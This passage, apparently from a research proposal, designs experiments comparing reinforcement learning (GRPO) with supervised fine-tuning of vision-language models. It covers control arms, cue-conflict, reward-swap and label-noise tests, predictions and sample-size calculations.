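| SFT with varied prompts | Whether one fixed instruction made the model rigid |
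| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Whether the wording of the labels did the damage |
| RL (GRPO, scored on the right name) | The method in question |
| RL with a random reward | Whether the score has to depend on the right answer |

The arm stopped at equal ID accuracy should be a short run with a complete learning-rate schedule. Lu and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run is saved while the rate is still high, and it may do worse than a short run that finished its schedule.

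In the KL-matched arm, the researchers vary the learning rate and length of SFT until the SFT model's KL divergence from the starting model equals the RL model's. They should measure this divergence on both the training photographs and unrelated images. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model, even though the RL model's outputs had moved further from the starting model in KL. If that happened here, closeness to the starting model in KL could not fully explain why the RL model kept more.

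The arm without hard photographs uses Lu and colleagues' filter. A variant that drops the same number of photographs at random would show whether the smaller training set matters. The random-reward arm scores each answer by a coin toss and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. This effectively switches off GRPO's filter, because eight coin tosses all agree less than 1% of the time.

Another control requires no training. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL to rate image quality. On unfamiliar image collections, the average of many ratings from the starting model was often as good as a single rating from the tuned model. Reward tuning had mainly made the ratings less random there. The equivalent test for object names is to sample, say, 32 answers from the starting model and take the most common one. If that answer is correct as often as the RL model's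 on drawings, RL has taught the model little about drawings.

### The cue-conflict test

Li and colleagues also provide the best published protocol for the first test of the goal itself. They added a piece of text to the prompt, such as a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source. In one version of the training data, the text matched the image's quality about 90% of the time. In the other, it was shuffled at random. They then tested both models with the text matching, reversed, shuffled and removed, and calculated

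I = (T_match − S_match) − (T_reverse − S_reverse).

*T* is the score of the model trained with the tied cue, and *S* is the score of the model trained with the shuffled cue. If tied training improved the model's judgment of images, the improvement should remain when the cue is reversed, and *I* should be near zero. A large *I* means the model relies on the cue.

The score was the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. With the statement about the source, the tied model scored 0.881 when the text matched and −0.027 when it was reversed. The shuffled model scored about 0.82 in both cases, so the value of *I* was 0.90. Even the number of times a neutral sentence was repeated gave an *I* of 0.30, and an arbitrary letter A or B gave 0.05.

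When Li and colleagues gave the starting model a high or a low preliminary rating for the same image, its own ratings differed by 0.82 points on average. After GRPO with shuffled ratings, the difference fell to 0.007 points. Reward tuning therefore removed a shortcut that was useless in the training data and strengthened it when it was useful. They trained no SFT model for comparison and tested only text cues.

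The proposed test puts the cue in the image, as the background, and compares all eight arms. Suppose an arm trained on tied backgrounds names 95% of objects correctly on their usual backgrounds and 70% on their partner objects' backgrounds, while the same arm trained on shuffled backgrounds scores 92% and 91% in those two conditions. Then I is (95 − 92) − (70 − 91) = 24 points.

The researchers should also count how often the model gives each wrong answer. Shown a crane on grass, the model can answer "crane", "quail" or something else, and only "quail" is evidence of the shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) does this for robots, with a measure called shortcut degree. In its test, each task was paired with a camera angle during training, and the pairings were swapped afterwards. One model never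 completed the task it was told to do, but its shortcut degree of 0.65 showed that it was often doing the task paired with the camera angle.

A model that always answers "crane" would never be misled by a background, so the test must also change the object and leave the background alone. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine the two kinds of change in one score:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R)).

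For naming objects, R would be the share of pictures for which the model's answer changes when only the background changes, and S the share for which it changes correctly when only the object changes. A model that always gives the same answer has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores zero. This avoids the fault in Xu's video measure, which counted every unchanged answer as a shortcut.

Liu and colleagues added distracting objects to the training images of supervised robots. The robots' visual score rose from 0.28 to 0.51, and nearby objects diverted them 36% of the time, down from 68%. A model trained with SFT can evidently learn to ignore a cue when the images make the cue unreliable, so RL and SFT have to be compared on the same version of the images.

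Results for usual and swapped backgrounds should be reported separately, because the mix of the two can determine which model has the better average. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) points out that a model's expected error changes linearly with the share of misleading questions. Suppose model A gets 10% of pictures with usual backgrounds wrong and 60% of those with swapped backgrounds, while model B gets 20% and 30% wrong. Model A makes fewer errors overall until swapped backgrounds reach a quarter of the test, after which model B makes fewer.

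Finally, the researchers could repeat the test on the swapped pictures with a warning added to the prompt. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used a prompt that tells the model to beware of misleading features and to describe them before it answers. If a similar warning fixes the errors, the model could already recognise the object but had misjudged what the question was about.

### The reward-swap test

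The cue-conflict test has a weakness with pretrained models: they probably tend to name the bird in a picture even without the reward, so the reward may have little to do with their success. The reward-swap test trains the model on the same pictures under two different rewards. If rewards teach goals, the property of the picture that the model bases its answer on should change with the reward.

Researchers have done something similar with supervised training. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) trained small networks to name objects by shape or by colour. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on artificial images in which the researchers could set how often a shape and a colour appeared together.

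The proposed version has ten kinds of object, ten backgrounds and ten made-up words. In 90% of the pictures, the object and the background belong to the same word. For example, "dax" means both crane and water, and "wug" means both quail and grass. The model is asked only which word fits the picture. When a crane stands on grass, one reward gives a point for "dax" and the other for "wug".

The model would never produce these words by chance, so it first needs a round of SFT to learn them. That round should use only pictures in which the object and the background agree, so that it doesn't teach the model which one counts.

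The test uses new pictures in which the object and the background always correspond to different answers. The swap score is the percentage of answers that match the object after training with the object reward, minus the percentage that match it after training with the background reward. If the percentages are 95% and 15%, the score is 80 points. If they are 90% and 88%, the choice of reward has made almost no difference. The researchers would run the same test with SFT, using labels that match either the object or the background.

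Each trained model should then be tested on unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar backgrounds. If robustness follows the rewarded property, performance should drop little when the other property changes, which is the background for the model trained with the object reward and the object for the model trained with the background reward.

The object and the background have to be about equally easy to learn. In the 2018 experiments, the network needed fewer examples to learn to sort by colour than by shape, because a single pixel can be enough to identify a colour. If the backgrounds were much easier to learn than the objects, either reward might produce a model that relies on the background.

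RL could easily do worse than SFT on this test. Suppose that after the first round of SFT, the model follows the object 99% of the time when the object and background disagree. If RL then rewards the model for following the background, only about 8% of groups of eight answers to these pictures would contain a rewarded answer, while SFT would show the model the right word for every one of them. A lower swap score for RL would be strong evidence against the idea that rewards teach a goal better than SFT does.

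### The label-noise test

Neither of these tests measures memorisation, so a separate set of runs gives wrong labels to 2,000 of the 10,000 training photographs. Half of these labels are random, and the other half are the starting model's most frequent wrong answer for the photograph, the method used in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. In most of that study's text-only experiments, test accuracy stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the training answers were wrong, so 20% shouldn't ruin the training.

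The measure is how often the model gives the planted label for a training photograph, minus how often a model trained on the correct labels gives the same wrong answer. The subtraction matters most when the planted label is plausible, because a model can then give it by mistake without having memorised it. If the two rates are 30% and 18%, the model has memorised 12% of the planted labels and would have given the other 18% anyway.

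*From Exploration to Exploitation* comes close to this with GRPO alone. It tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four photographs of each of 37 pet breeds, in some runs with wrong labels chosen at random. Accuracy on new photographs was 59.2% before training, 70.7% after training on correct labels, 68.5% when half the labels were wrong and 54.7% when all were wrong. Because that last figure is below the accuracy before training, it suggests that the model learned something from the random labels.

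The runs should last at least 20 passes through the data, with memorised labels counted along the way. A single pass would only show that GRPO memorises random labels slowly.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the rows for arms compare each arm's accuracy on ImageNet-R with RL's. "RL ahead" means RL is more accurate, and "level" means the two differ by less than 2 points.

| Arm or test | Task goal | Closeness to start | Filtering | Training data | Less fitting |
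|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned SFT | RL ahead | RL ahead | RL ahead | RL ahead | RL ahead |
| SFT at equal ID accuracy | RL ahead | RL ahead if its KL is smaller | RL ahead | RL ahead | Level |
| SFT at equal KL | RL ahead | Level | RL ahead | RL ahead | Level if ID accuracy is equal too |
| SFT without hard photographs | RL ahead | Gap shrinks only if KL does | Level | RL ahead | RL ahead |
| SFT with varied prompts | RL ahead | RL ahead | RL ahead | Gap shrinks, mainly on new instructions | RL ahead |
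| SFT on own correct answers | RL ahead | Gap shrinks only if KL does | Gap shrinks | Level | RL ahead |
| RL with random reward | RL ahead | Level at equal KL | RL ahead | No firm prediction | Random reward level or ahead |
| Cue conflict | RL follows the background less than SFT | Same reliance at equal KL | RL follows it more, as does SFT without hard photographs | Same reliance with the same data | Same reliance at equal ID accuracy |
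| Reward swap | Higher score for RL | Low score for any model near the start | Lower score for RL | Equal scores with the same data | Equal scores at equal ID accuracy |
| Planted labels | No firm prediction | Few of either kind | Few random labels, more plausible ones | No firm prediction | Equal at equal training accuracy |

If RL doesn't beat tuned SFT on the drawings, there is no RL advantage left to explain. If one of the other SFT arms matches RL on the drawings, the goal account isn't needed to explain that result, though it could still be right about the cue-conflict test.

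The evidence would count directly against the goal account if RL followed the background as often as SFT at equal ID accuracy, if RL's swap score were no higher than SFT's, or if the random reward did as well as the real one on drawings. It would also count against the account if RL looked better only in the runs where every crane stood in water, because that would mean RL had preserved a useful habit and learned nothing about the goal.

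Several causes may each explain part of the gap, so a final SFT run should combine the controls, with varied prompts, no hard photographs, the model's own answers and a matched KL. If RL still beat that run on swapped backgrounds and also had the higher swap score, I would take seriously the explanation that the RL model has learned the task goal.

### How many pictures and runs

If two models each answer n separate test pictures and both have an accuracy of about p, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

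m = 1.96 √(2p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy and 1,000 pictures per model, m is 4.4 points, which is larger than many reported gaps between SFT and RL. Reducing m to 2 points takes about 4,800 pictures per model. Even then, a true difference of 2 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 9,800 pictures per model.

Testing both models on the same pictures helps a great deal, because most pictures are easy or hard for both. Only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If b and c are the shares that only the first and only the second model gets right, the margin becomes

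m = 1.96 √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

With b = 7% and c = 5%, 1,000 pictures give a margin of 2.1 points. If both models were 50% accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, b and c would each be 25%, and the margin would be back at 4.4 points.

To show that two arms perform equally well, the whole 95% interval for the difference between them should lie within 2 points of zero. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real one. If the true difference is zero and the models disagree on 12% of pictures, an 80% chance of meeting this standard requires about 3,200 pictures.

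ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the 20 classes with new backgrounds have only 1,000 in total. Using 240 unused training photographs per class instead would provide 4,800.

More pictures don't reduce the variation between training runs. In Chaudhry's text-only experiment, the standard deviation over three GRPO runs ranged from 0.5 to 3.9 points, depending on the training questions. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points in both arms, the margin on the difference between their averages is 3.4 points with three runs each, 2.2 with five and 1.4 with ten. The number of runs usually limits precision more than the number of pictures does. Five runs per arm seems a sensible minimum, with the same five random seeds and orders of photographs in every arm. The final intervals should come from resampling both the runs and the pictures.

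Eight arms, two versions of the images and five seeds make 80 runs, and the reward-swap and label-noise tests add about 40 more. Chaudhry's smaller study took 253 GPU hours. A team that can't run the full design should keep the RL arm and the SFT arm that matches its in-distribution accuracy, and run the cue-conflict test on both.

### Choosing settings without the test data

Jin and colleagues found that RL rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint, so picking checkpoints by their OOD scores would give SFT an advantage that no developer has in practice. The team should make all choices using a separate set of ordinary photographs, and test on the drawings and swapped backgrounds only once, at the end.

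Choosing the learning rate by ID accuracy alone can be unfair to SFT, because it may favour the high rates that often caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' SFT models. A reasonable rule is to take the lowest learning rate that comes within 1 point of the best ID accuracy. The same rule and search size should apply to RL.

Plotting the ID and OOD accuracies of the other SFT runs from this search gives the reference line for Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness. If the RL models sit well above a line through dozens of SFT runs, that is better evidence than a comparison with one matched checkpoint.

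The team should also write down beforehand which comparisons matter and what would refute each prediction. Chaudhry did this, and one of the main predictions was wrong. With seven comparisons against RL, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive could approach 30%.

### What could still go wrong

An experiment can't match SFT and GRPO on every measure of training at once. Lu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps, but each step used 128 answers in GRPO and 16 in SFT. In Chaudhry's comparison on mixed questions, both methods had the same number of sampled answers, but SFT took almost seven times as many training steps. The simplest choice is to give both methods the same photographs and number of passes, and to add one SFT run that uses as much computing time as GRPO.

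A model may identify the object correctly but answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. Besides checking the written answer, the researchers can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the 100 class names. If an arm does badly on written answers but well on this measure, it has a formatting problem. Small differences in hardware or software can also change the results. Chaudhry found that testing the same text-only model on another machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the researchers should test all arms on the same machine.

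The starting model has probably seen many ImageNet photographs and drawings in pretraining. Every arm shares that advantage at first, but an arm that changes the model less will keep more of it. It helps to report separately how many pictures only the starting model gets right and how many only the tuned model gets right. Testing on newly made drawings would be better still. The pasted backgrounds are new, but the objects on them may not be.

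Finally, a result from a model with 3 or 7 billion parameters may not hold for larger ones. When Li and colleagues replaced their reward-tuned models' written reasoning with reasoning about a different image, the rank correlation fell from 0.893 to 0.809 for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.819 to 0.393 for the one with 32 billion. The larger model relied on its reasoning much more, even though both were trained with the same kind of reward and the same images. Repeating at least the cue-conflict test with a larger model, and with a VLM from another developer, would show whether the answer depends on the model.
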